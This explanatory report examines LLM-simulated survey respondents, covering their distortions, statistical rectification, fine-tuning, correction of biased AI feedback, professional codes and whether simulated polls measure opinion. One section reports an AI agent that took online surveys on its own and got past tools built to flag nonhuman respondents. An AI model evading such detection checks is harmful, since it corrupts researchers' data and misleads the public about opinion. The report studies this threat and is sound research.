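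These explanations fit the stereotypes in the music study, but none of the researchers trained a model on different text to see whether the stereotypes changed. Ma and colleagues tested the simpler idea that models are worst at simulating groups who write less of the training text. Across all genres, they found the reverse for three of the four traits they examined, as richer, more educated and white respondents were slightly harder to simulate than others. Only gender fit the idea, with women harder to simulate than men. On popular genres alone, however, white respondents were easier to simulate.

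Models also have more factual knowledge than the public. This explains why Pew's doubles and the Columbia twins so often answered factual questions correctly, but not why simulated people give uniform answers to questions with no correct answer, such as whether most people are trustworthy. Knowledge about groups might contribute, because a model trained on more text about how conservatives differ from liberals could apply the difference too strictly. The smallest model in the American comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, did have the lowest typical excess, but it also differs from the others in many ways besides knowledge.

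Ignorance of recent events is the easiest cause to test, because researchers can add the news to the prompt, but adding it only made Verasight's simulated people more alike. Such ignorance can explain why Pew's doubles missed the fall in Republican support for Trump, but not the distortions in musical taste, since the music survey dates from 2012, long before these models were trained.

Better instructions don't solve the problem either. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė told the models to use the full scale and not to give socially desirable answers, but the answers still varied too little. Adding an instruction against bias, or examples of real people's complete answers, didn't close the gap with human data. Kolluri and colleagues brought simulated answers closer to real ones by training a model on human responses instead of changing the prompt.

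### Do newer models narrow the gap?

The Lithuanian audit is the best test because it includes successive model versions from the same companies. It scores each model from 0 to 1 on how well its answers match people's in five ways, including the distribution of answers, the correlations between questions and the differences between groups.

| Company | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 0.79 | Claude Opus 4.8: 0.74 |
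| Zhipu | GLM-5.1: 0.71 | GLM-5.2: 0.64 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 0.61 | GPT-5.5: 0.61 |
| MiniMax | M2.7: 0.81 | M3: 0.81 |

None of these four companies' models clearly improved from one version to the next. The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.814, about the same as the 0.824 of a statistical generator that uses no language model and copies the answer patterns of the other 163 employees. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.886. The audit's list of models dates from mid-June 2026, so later models could do better.

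Larger models and longer reasoning don't reliably help. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 over-determined answers more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the audit, more reasoning raised the score for three models and lowered it for three others. The averaged answers of all 37 models scored 0.56, worse than any single model, because averaging removes even more of the differences between people.

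A high score also doesn't guarantee useful data. MiniMax M3 had an R² of −0.24 on the test of predicting real employees' performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much older model, reached 0.30, slightly better than the formula fitted to real people.

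## How much human data does a simulation still need?

Researchers can get an accurate average from a distorted simulation without fixing the distortion. They ask some of the real people being simulated the same question, measure the average error in the simulated answers, and subtract it. This correction is called rectification. How much it reduces the need for human data depends on how well the simulation predicts each person's answer, and so far the reduction has mostly been small.

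### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Suppose a town has 10,100 residents and a simulated double of each one, and the local paper has just reported that the new data centre will draw on the reservoir. The council asks 100 randomly chosen residents whether they still support the project, and puts the same question to all the doubles.

| | Say yes |
|---|---|
| Doubles of the 10,000 residents the council didn't ask | 58% |
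| Doubles of the 100 residents it asked | 61% |
| The 100 residents themselves | 52% |

Where the council can check the doubles, they are 9 points too high. It subtracts 9 points from 58% and estimates support at 49%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. If Y is a person's real answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and f is the simulated one, the estimate is

estimate = average of f over the N simulated people + average of (Y − f) over the n people asked

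If the doubles overstated support by 30 points instead of 9, the correction would grow to match. A constant error therefore does no harm. The harm comes from errors that vary from person to person, as the variance of the estimate shows:

variance = Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

With 10,000 doubles, the first term is close to zero. More doubles can't shrink the second term, because it depends on the number of people asked. Suppose that 45 of the 100 residents say yes and their doubles agree, 32 say no and their doubles agree, 7 say yes but their doubles say no, and 16 say no but their doubles say yes. The standard error is then 4.7 points, compared with 5.0 points for the 100 human answers alone.

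Poor doubles can even make the result worse. If simulated and real answers vary equally and have a correlation of r, then Var(Y − f) is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the real answers. Below a correlation of 0.5, the council would do better to ignore the doubles. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic dealt with this in *PPI++* (2023) by giving the simulated answers a weight, λ:

estimate = average of Y + λ × (average of f over the N simulated people − average of f over the n people asked)

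A weight of 0 leaves out the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The best weight is Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)], which is about 0.55 here. This makes the estimate 52% + 0.55 × (58% − 61%), or about 50%, with a standard error of 4.2 points. The estimate is below 52% because the doubles of the people the council asked were more supportive than the other doubles, which suggests that the council happened to pick slightly too many supporters.

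The method assumes that the people asked are a random sample of the population that the doubles represent, or that the researcher can weight them to match it. It also assumes that the same model and prompt produce all the simulated answers, and that the model hasn't learned from the human answers used for the correction. If it had, its errors on those people would look smaller than its errors on everyone else. The method treats the human answers as the truth, so if opponents of the data centre tend to ignore the council's letter, the corrected estimate will be too high as well. The guarantee applies to the average over many possible samples. Hullman and colleagues point out that no method can promise an unbiased estimate from a single sample.

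A related method, design-based supervised learning, subtracts the whole average error from the simulated average, which for a simple average is the same as using a weight of 1. The researcher can ask some groups more often than others, as long as she knows everyone's chance of selection. If she asks one renter in ten and one homeowner in a hundred, each homeowner's error counts ten times as much as each renter's.

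### What a simulation is worth in people

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out how many human answers the method saves. With the best weight and far more simulated people than real ones, the variance is the usual one multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between simulated and human answers across people. The answers of n people are then as precise as those of

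n / (1 − r²)

people without a simulation. This number is called the effective sample size.

| Correlation across people | 100 people are worth | People needed to match 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 104 | 960 |
| 0.35 | 114 | 878 |
| 0.50 | 133 | 750 |
| 0.70 | 196 | 510 |
| 0.90 | 526 | 190 |

The Columbia twins, with their average correlation of 0.20, are in the top row. An unlimited supply of them would save a researcher 4 interviews in every 100. At a correlation of 0.7, an unlimited supply would almost double the value of each interview, and ten simulated people for every real one would already make 100 real people as informative as about 180. Chen and colleagues show that when real and simulated answers are both yes or no, no other unbiased method can give a more precise estimate from the same predictions in large samples.

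Four interviews in 100 is a small gain, but an uncorrected simulation is even less useful. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, the twins' average error was about a third of a standard deviation, which equals the standard error for nine randomly chosen people (1/√9 = 1/3). By this rough calculation, the uncorrected average of any number of twins is about as accurate as the average of ten people or fewer. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) develops a formal measure of this kind for yes-or-no questions.

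The correction also works for model judges, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. If the judge that favoured long answers and ranked the wrong chatbot first labels a very large number of questions, 100 human labels used to correct it are as useful as 220 human labels alone. With the judge that made random errors, they are as useful as 195. The biased judge is more useful after correction because it erred only towards long answers, so its verdicts for the short answer are always right. The company would need about 780 human labels alone, or about 350 with the biased judge, to have an 80% chance of confirming that people prefer the short-answer chatbot.

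In an experiment, how much a simulation reduces the number of participants needed depends on the correlation between its predictions and people's real responses within each group. Suppose a simulation predicts exactly how much a leaflet raises vaccination but can't tell which people in either group are more likely to get vaccinated. Its correlation within the groups is 0, so it doesn't reduce the number of participants needed. With a correlation of 0.2, the ministry that needed 2,450 people per group to detect a 4-point effect would still need about 2,350.

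Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested whether today's twins meet this standard. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data and found that twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about which people differed from the average. The tasks had no obvious connection to the personal information in the prompts, so the researchers added a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. This was an easier case because a person's party bears directly on the answer. Newer models and fuller profiles improved some scores there but didn't reliably reduce the number of people needed. With few human answers, the gains in precision were often unstable, partly because researchers have to estimate the best weight from those same answers.

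### Prompting, fine-tuning or correcting

A researcher with a limited number of human answers can also use them to improve the simulation by training the model further on them, which is called fine-tuning. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning, prompting and correction on three US survey questions. One asked people to list everything they had eaten in a day, which was used to calculate average calories. The others asked whether people live better than their parents did at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of their decisions.

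The researchers used four small or cheap models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and corrected each simulation with 100 people's answers. The errors in the table are percentages of the true value, averaged over the three questions. For example, an estimate of 1,943 calories a day would be a 10% error if the true value were 1,766.

| How the researchers informed the model | Error, uncorrected | Error, weight of 1 | Error, best weight | Gain in effective sample size, best weight |
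|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile in the prompt | 56% | 11% | 4.3% | 3–6% |
| Persona written from earlier answers | 51% | 9% | 5.4% | 1–14% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier rounds of the survey | 35% | 7% | 2.8% | 1–3% |
| Fine-tuning on other opinion questions | 86% | 19% | 3.5% | 1–2% |

Without correction, all four methods did worse on average than a crude baseline with an error of 24%. The baseline reused people's diets from another day and picked random answers to the opinion questions.

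The low errors in the fourth column come mostly from the 100 people. The best weights averaged only about 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates made little use of the simulation. The last column shows the simulation's own contribution. The largest gain, 14%, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. With the full correction, a weight of 1, the average effective sample size fell by 32% to 43%, as the formula predicts for correlations well below 0.5, so a researcher would have done better using only the 100 human answers.

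Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 answers to the diet question between fine-tuning and correction. No answer can be used for both, because the model must not have seen the answers used to measure its error. The error was lowest with 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. It averaged about 1.2% when at most 200 went to fine-tuning and 3.0% when at least 600 did. Heavier fine-tuning raised the gain in effective sample size from 0.3% to 1.2%, or 12 extra people per 1,000. Krsteski and colleagues recommend keeping most of the answers for correction, unless the researcher mainly wants the best simulator for follow-up questions. The recommendation is based on a single question, and stronger models might change the balance.

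Fine-tuning helps more when a researcher needs whole questionnaires instead of one average. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) trained models on nine of the European Social Survey's questions about personal values and tested them on 12 others. Training on one answer at a time cut the distance between simulated and real distributions of answers from 0.075 to 0.024, where 0 means identical. But the simulated people's answers to related questions didn't correlate as real people's do. The average error in Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a set of questions measures the same thing, was 0.36 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

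To fix this, Huang and colleagues trained a second model on complete questionnaires to learn which answers tend to come from the same person. It produces 16 candidate questionnaires per respondent, and the software chooses among them so that the totals for each question match the first model's predictions. If 70% of the candidates are satisfied with their lives and the first model predicts 60%, satisfied candidates become less likely to make the final sample. The error on Cronbach's alpha fell to 0.08, and the distance on single questions stayed at 0.024.

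In a smaller test with 1,000 training respondents instead of 28,268, the alpha error was still only 0.07, while the distance on single questions was 0.054. A modest sample of complete questionnaires seems to be enough to learn how answers fit together, but matching the share of people who choose each answer takes more data. The researchers also used simulated shoppers to set a price and stock level, then tested the decision on 97 real people's answers. Their method earned the highest profit, but its lead over a simpler kind of fine-tuning was too small to rule out chance.

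### Rules for published research

A simulation that matches people on the questions a researcher checked may not match them on others, even if it has been fine-tuned. Hullman and colleagues call relying on it anyway "heuristic validation" and contrast this with "statistical calibration", their term for corrections like the ones above.

Hullman and colleagues draw on econometric work by Ludwig and colleagues to say when researchers may substitute simulated answers for human ones. The model must not have seen the study's scenarios in training, and its errors must be unrelated to anything in the analysis. Even an accurate model can fail the second condition, because small errors distort a comparison if they differ between the groups, as with the flu leaflet. They cite a test by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but estimates based on those labels were off by about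 30%, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Researchers could check the second condition for their own study only by collecting the human answers they hoped to do without. Hullman and colleagues therefore reserve uncorrected simulations for exploratory work, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing which designs to try on people.

Researchers can also soundly claim that a simulation works across a whole family of situations if they define the family in advance and test a random sample from it. Manning and Horton first defined every scenario they cared about, as one could for a money game by listing each combination of players and stakes. They tested a random sample of these scenarios on people, used some of them to choose the prompt, and measured accuracy on the rest. Because the sample was random, the measured accuracy applies to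 the full list, with a margin of error, even if the model had memorised some of the scenarios. It doesn't apply to a game that isn't on the list.

Calibration is valid, but it may not be worth the effort. In a study by Broska and colleagues, 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas raised the effective size of a sample of 10,000 human decisions to at most 11,275. Pew pays respondents an average of $11 per survey, so 1,275 more of them would cost about $14,000. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human answers to estimate the model's error would be just as happy using those answers alone. They see a stronger case for calibration in fields such as health, where precision matters a great deal and the budget limits the number of participants.

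### Correcting the labels that train a chatbot

A company can apply the same subtraction while training on AI feedback. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, adapted direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model. It adjusts the chatbot so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more likely relative to the other, by minimising a penalty much like the one for reward models. Xia and colleagues correct the penalty for the AI labeller's errors, using a smaller set of pairs that have both AI and human labels:

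corrected penalty = penalty on all AI-labelled pairs − (penalty on the double-labelled pairs with AI labels − penalty on the same pairs with human labels)

The term in brackets removes an estimate of the labeller's influence, and it is zero if the two kinds of label always agree. The method also reweights the human-labelled pairs if a different chatbot wrote their answers.

In the main tests, the researchers imitated AI labels by randomly flipping 40% of the labels in existing preference datasets. They then restored the original label on a fifth of the pairs. The last column of the table shows a more realistic test, in which a small Qwen model labelled the pairs and a larger one stood in for people. The two models agreed on only 62% of pairs. Each figure in the table is the share of comparisons in which a model judge preferred the chatbot's answer to a reference answer.

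| Training | Summaries, flipped labels | Dialogue, flipped labels | Dialogue, small model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Mixed labels, all treated alike | 65% | 55% | 72% |
| Mixed labels, corrected | 79% | 67% | 79% |
| Only correct labels | 80% | 68% | 84% |

With flipped labels, the correction closed about 90% of the gap between mixed and correct labels, compared with about 60% for the small model's labels. Random flips are an easy case because they don't favour any kind of answer, such as long ones. A second method, which doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry formula and generates new answers during training, closed less of the gap. On summaries, it won 72% of comparisons, compared with 66% for mixed labels and 85% for correct ones.

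Xia and colleagues don't report results for a chatbot trained only on the fifth of pairs with correct labels, so it isn't clear how much the AI labels added to the human ones. Simulated survey answers did poorly by that measure. Xia and colleagues also didn't have people judge the finished chatbots.

### Where the correction stops

The council's 9-point correction applies only to one question, in one town, at one time. If the council next asks about a bypass, the doubles may be 9 points too low, and it can find that out only by asking residents. It can put both questions to the same 100 people, so a new question doesn't require a new sample. Carrying a correction over to other people is also risky. Wang and colleagues estimated the twins' errors among the original participants in the study of party perceptions and applied those estimates to the Twin-2K-500 participants, who hadn't taken part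 in it. This works only if the twins err in the same way for both groups, which the researchers couldn't check because they had no human answers from the second group.

A correction for the whole population can also make the estimate for one group worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied a single correction to the diet simulation, the error fell in six of the seven groups they examined, including men and Mexican Americans, but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Correcting each group separately would avoid this, but it requires enough human respondents in each group. If only 10 of the council's 100 residents are under 25, the standard error for young people's support is about 16 points if the estimate uses only their answers and not the doubles'.

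Rectification changes the average but doesn't change the individual simulated answers. In the council's sample, 23 of the 100 doubles gave a different answer from their residents, and subtracting 9 points from the total corrects none of those answers. If a councillor interviewed the 61 doubles who said yes, to learn what people like about the data centre, 16 of them would represent residents who oppose it.

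## When is a person's answer itself the thing being measured?

The council that corrected its simulated residents treated the real residents' answers as the truth. That makes sense when the question is whether the town supports the data centre, because the council wants to know the residents' opinion. If it had asked how much water the site will draw from the reservoir, the residents could only have guessed, and a water meter would be more accurate.

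### Answers that a better instrument can replace

Some human answers are evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on the person answering. A reviewer can be wrong about whether a program works, and a bilingual reader can be wrong about whether a translation is accurate. In principle, a company loses nothing by replacing the reviewer with a more reliable test, as Tencent did when it checked maths answers against known solutions.

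Sometimes a person's answer is itself what the researcher wants to know. A person's preference or pain exists whether or not anybody asks about it, so a simulation can forecast it correctly, but only the person can report it. Consent and votes are acts, so they don't exist until the person performs them. Even a perfect forecast of them doesn't entitle a surgeon to operate or put a candidate in office.

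People sometimes answer for others. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main US professional body for pollsters, defines research participants as human beings in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). The definition includes children and others who can't consent directly, for whom a parent, guardian or other proxy decides or provides information. A model might predict a child's answers better than a parent can. But the parent may answer because they are responsible for the child, and predicting more accurately doesn't make a model responsible.

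A single survey can involve both kinds of answer. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), from an AAPOR task force on AI, cites an experiment in which a language model turned transcripts of telephone interviews into a dataset, with 97% accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The model recorded the answers, which can be done rightly or wrongly, but people still supplied the opinions.

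Preference labels are harder to classify. When a contractor picks the better of two replies to a maths question, her label is evidence about which one is correct. When she picks the friendlier of two replies, the company wants to know what its users like. She usually isn't the user who asked, so her label is a forecast of someone else's preference. A model judge that replaces her also forecasts that preference, so the company should compare how well each predicts what users prefer.

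### Does a simulated poll measure opinion?

A measurement has to respond to the thing it measures. If a resident turns against the data centre on Tuesday, she will probably answer a pollster differently on Wednesday than she would have on Monday. Her simulated double's answer won't change unless somebody updates its profile or prompt. Rothschild and colleagues therefore call a simulated response a "model-based approximation" of what a person might say. *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, imagines a campaign manager who asks a model what undecided voters thought of last night's debate. The model's answer may be right, but "no voter actually gave" that answer.

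This argument holds even if simulations are accurate. A weather forecast can be closer to the true temperature than a thermometer hanging in the sun, but only the thermometer would register an unexpected cold front. Pew's doubles missed such a change when Republicans' approval of Trump fell.

One reply is that ordinary polls also depend on calculation. Suppose half of a town's adults are under 50, but a pollster reaches 80 older people and only 20 younger ones. If 40% of the older group and 70% of the younger group support the data centre, 46 of the 100 respondents support it. To match the town, the pollster counts each younger person four times as much as each older one and publishes 55%.

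In multilevel regression and poststratification, a pollster fits a statistical model of how answers vary with traits such as age, education and region, then uses it to estimate support among every combination of those traits. She weights each estimate by the number of people of that type in the census and adds them up. Her figure for young graduates in one rural county may come almost entirely from other people's answers. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fake Plastic Voters* that campaigns already use electorates built by such methods to explore "what-if" scenarios.

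A weighted poll still differs from a simulation, because the weighted figure falls if the younger respondents turn against the data centre next week. The pollster can also publish her assumptions for others to check, while Rothschild and colleagues warn that a language model may extrapolate beyond human data in opaque ways. But these are differences of degree. A statistical estimate for a county where the pollster reached nobody is also a forecast, and a simulation corrected with 100 fresh answers does respond to opinion, through those 100 people. For any published figure, it is therefore useful to ask how much people's current answers could have changed it.

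Another reply is that many decisions need only a forecast. Mother Jones gives the example of a soda company choosing whether to advertise its regular or cherry cola, where a mistake may hardly matter. Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* compares questioning a chatbot to the analysis of social media posts that campaigns have done for years, and suggests that a model will often predict people's responses at least as well as a human political expert. Campaigns often act on strategists' hunches, which aren't measurements either.

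This reply is right about choices that can be judged by their results, such as which cola sells. It works less well for groups that are hard to survey. The same essay presents simulation as a way to get data on populations too small to poll, but Rothschild and colleagues expect simulations to be less accurate for populations that are more expensive to reach.

Simulation also fails when a figure is supposed to represent people's views. James Bisbee, the political scientist who compared ChatGPT's survey answers with people's, told Mother Jones that politicians rely on polls to understand the public and adjust what they do in office. If they relied on simulations instead, people who had changed their minds would have no way to show it. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies how campaigns use technology, worries that leaders could reflect an artificial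 public's views back to the real one. Verian's *What is “Synthetic Sample”* makes a similar point about legitimacy in public policy, though Verian is a research agency that sells surveys of real people.

### What a campaign can ask simulated voters

Political campaigns often use focus groups, guided discussions among about six to ten people, both to make forecasts and to understand voters. Novelli and colleagues propose rules for when a party may simulate a focus group. They first ask what the group is for, then how serious the consequences of a wrong result would be, and finally how closely the simulation is tied to real data.

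| Purpose | Internal brainstorming | Reversible decisions | High stakes, such as paid advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how voters form and justify their views | People | People | People |
| Comparing messages and testing scenarios | Persona prompts or simulated voters based on real data | Simulated voters based on real data, preferably corrected by people | Simulation corrected by people, then a test with people before launch |

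They illustrate the rules with an invented campaign in which a party has three messages for swing voters. Simulated voters respond most to message A, although they doubt its credibility, and show little interest in message C. The party then runs three focus groups with real swing voters, whose doubts about A differ from the simulated voters' and who respond most strongly to B. It chooses B, simulates an opponent's attacks on it, and finds that its cost is a weakness. The party rewrites the message and tests it in a final live focus group before buying advertisements.

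The example follows the rule that simulation may narrow the options but only people may approve one. However, narrowing is also a decision, and the simulation could have been wrong to reject C, since it was wrong about whether voters would prefer A or B. The party would never know if C was the best of the three. A party could reduce this risk by including at least one rejected message in each live test.

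Novelli and colleagues give two kinds of reason for always using people to understand voters. The first is that current simulations tend to agree too much, drift from their assigned characters and suppress minority views. In one experiment they cite, simulated groups kept repeating opinions and soon ran out of new points. Better models might fix these faults. The second is that the party wants to observe how people influence one another in conversation, including their silences and interruptions. A simulation could at best forecast those conversations, and a party that hasn't watched real ones would find it hard to judge the forecast.

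Human focus groups have serious weaknesses too. A dominant person can steer the discussion, and people who have time to attend may differ from other voters. But cheap simulations add a temptation that Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping", in which a party faction reruns the simulation until it gets the answer it wants. They recommend having one team commission a simulation and another interpret it. They also worry that parties which stop running live groups will no longer know how to interpret them when an important decision requires it. They want parties to rule out some uses entirely, such as working out how to discourage a group from voting.

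### How good are the human answers?

Even honest human answers are an imperfect standard. Suppose people answer factual yes-or-no questions, such as whether a summary contains an error, and are right 80% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of theirs, agrees with them on only 77% of the questions (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20). A perfect model would agree on 80%. A model that repeated every human mistake would agree on 100%, so choosing the model with the highest agreement would select the least accurate of the three.

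Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. If most people wrongly believe that antibiotics cure colds, a hundred raters will approve bad medical advice that one doctor would reject. A model may match or beat the people who label the data, as some did on the photographs that Omar and colleagues used. The researchers could tell only because they had a standard other than the annotators' opinions. For code, that standard could be the result of running the program, and for a skin lesion it could be a biopsy.

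Disagreement also means different things depending on whether a question has a correct answer. If two people disagree about whether a program runs, at least one is wrong. If 60 people prefer one chatbot reply and 40 prefer another, all 100 can be right, and a majority label hides the preference of the 40. Sorting survey answers into categories falls between these cases. Rothschild and colleagues note that an open-ended answer can be ambiguous or belong in several categories, so there may be no single correct label. They suggest letting the model send uncertain cases to a person.

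People can also give wrong answers about themselves, because they misread questions or hide opinions they expect others to dislike. Novelli and colleagues mention "shy voters", who publicly conceal their support for a party but vote for it. A model trained on what these voters tell pollsters would learn to give the same misleading answers. An election result can reveal this error, but more polling would not.

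### Respondents who may not be people

In 2025, Sean Westwood, a professor of government at Dartmouth College, described an AI agent that could take online surveys on its own. It gave coherent answers and got past the tools researchers use to flag nonhuman respondents. In the abstract, which appears in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he argues that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human. In January 2026, he told Mother Jones that at least 4% of responses in an experiment on a major survey platform were nonhuman.

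If 4% of a poll's respondents are AI agents, their effect depends on how they answer. If 51% of the real respondents support a measure and every agent opposes it, the poll shows 49% support (0.96 × 51%) and the majority flips. This would take a coordinated effort. If the agents instead answered like Pew's doubles, with an average error of 12 points, they would typically move a result by about half a point (0.04 × 12). Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) warns that AI agents answer substantive questions differently from people, so researchers who can't detect them may get biased results.

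Other survey researchers dispute the scale of the problem. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when a person gives them the link, and agents that join a panel and maintain an identity there without human help. They accept that Westwood demonstrated an agent completing a survey, but say he didn't show that agents can survive undetected in a panel that tracks its members over time. They also object that he withheld his code, which limits misuse but prevents others from checking his result. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. A co-author of the reply works for Prolific, a company that recruits online participants, and Rothschild used to advise it.

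A newer study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found that AI chatbots are not yet infiltrating online surveys. Two of its authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher who wasn't involved, called the analysis "rigorous" but thought the challenge was broader and included coordinated human fraud. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman traced suspected bots to people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment. Because these respondents were outside the United States, their answers are not evidence of American opinion.

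Real participants may also use AI, as some of OpenAI's contractors did when they rated chatbot replies. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues point out that this can mean anything from tidying up the wording to having a tool write the whole answer. Tidying probably leaves the person's opinion intact, but if the tool writes the answer, the researcher may be recording the model's output as the person's opinion.

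### Checking a simulation against other simulations

AI-generated answers in the human data make simulations look more accurate than they are. Suppose a simulation matches people on 60% of answers and matches another AI on 90%, because the two models make similar mistakes. If 20% of the supposedly human answers come from that AI, the simulation's measured accuracy is 66% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90%), and it rises further as the AI share grows.

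Rectification doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the human answers come from humans. Suppose that 20 of the 100 residents the council asked had a chatbot answer for them, and that on average it gave the same answers as the doubles. The residents' apparent support would be 53.8% instead of 52%, and the measured error would be 7.2 points instead of 9. In general,

measured error = (1 − share of AI answers) × real error

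The corrected estimate would be 50.8% instead of 49%, turning a minority into a majority. If chatbots answered for everybody, the measured error would be zero, and the simulation would seem to need no correction. Nothing in the calculation would reveal the problem, because closer agreement between the simulated and supposedly human answers also makes the corrected estimate look more precise. Fine-tuning on such data has the same weakness, since the model would learn from other models' answers as if people had given them.

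The solution is to collect some answers whose origin the researcher can verify. Westwood thinks surveys from respected organisations such as Pew and YouGov are probably still free of AI. Pew selects home addresses at random, so an AI agent can't simply sign up, but a real panel member could still consult a chatbot. Interviewing some people in person would be a stronger check. Researchers can also use results that don't depend on surveys, such as vote counts and sales, though these exist for only a few of the questions people ask.

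### What professional bodies require

AAPOR amended its code in June 2026 to cover simulated answers. The draft gave the reason that noting the source of responses helps ensure transparency about the method and "the authenticity of the data collected" (AAPOR's *Proposed Code for member review* (2026)). The draft mentioned "silicon samples" and "synthetic samples", but the final version refers to "responses". AAPOR's task force had argued for "responses" in May, on the grounds that generating answers with a model isn't a way of sampling people.

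Market researchers have a separate international code, issued by the International Chamber of Commerce and the research association ESOMAR (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025). More than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognise it. The table compares the two codes.

| | AAPOR | ICC/ESOMAR |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Researchers should not use "poll" or "survey" for data created through AI | No rule on these words |
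| Published results | State whether the sample is AI-generated or mixed, how the responses were generated and how many came from people | Disclose whether synthetic data played a significant role, and how far people oversaw the work |
| Clients | Make the same disclosures when delivering results | Tell the client about any synthetic data or personas, and the extent of human oversight |
| Participants | Answer questions about the research truthfully | Tell people at the start if a synthetic persona is collecting their data |

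Under AAPOR's rule, Verasight's THESEUS results are not a poll. The requirement to report the number of human responses makes it harder to mislead readers with a large simulated sample. A company with 100,000 synthetic respondents and no real ones would have to report zero human responses. ICC/ESOMAR leaves more to the researcher's judgement because it doesn't define what counts as a "significant" role.

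Neither code sets a maximum error for simulated answers. AAPOR requires researchers to describe how they validated the AI's output, but lets them say that this information is unknown. A company could follow the disclosure rules and still publish figures that are 12 points wrong, as long as it didn't knowingly mislead anyone or claim more confidence than its method justified. AAPOR can investigate alleged violations and ESOMAR can discipline its members, but a company that doesn't belong to either body or to an association that has adopted ESOMAR's code faces no such penalty. The codes also don't cover a news site that presents another company's simulated answers as what people think, as Axios did with Aaru's findings.
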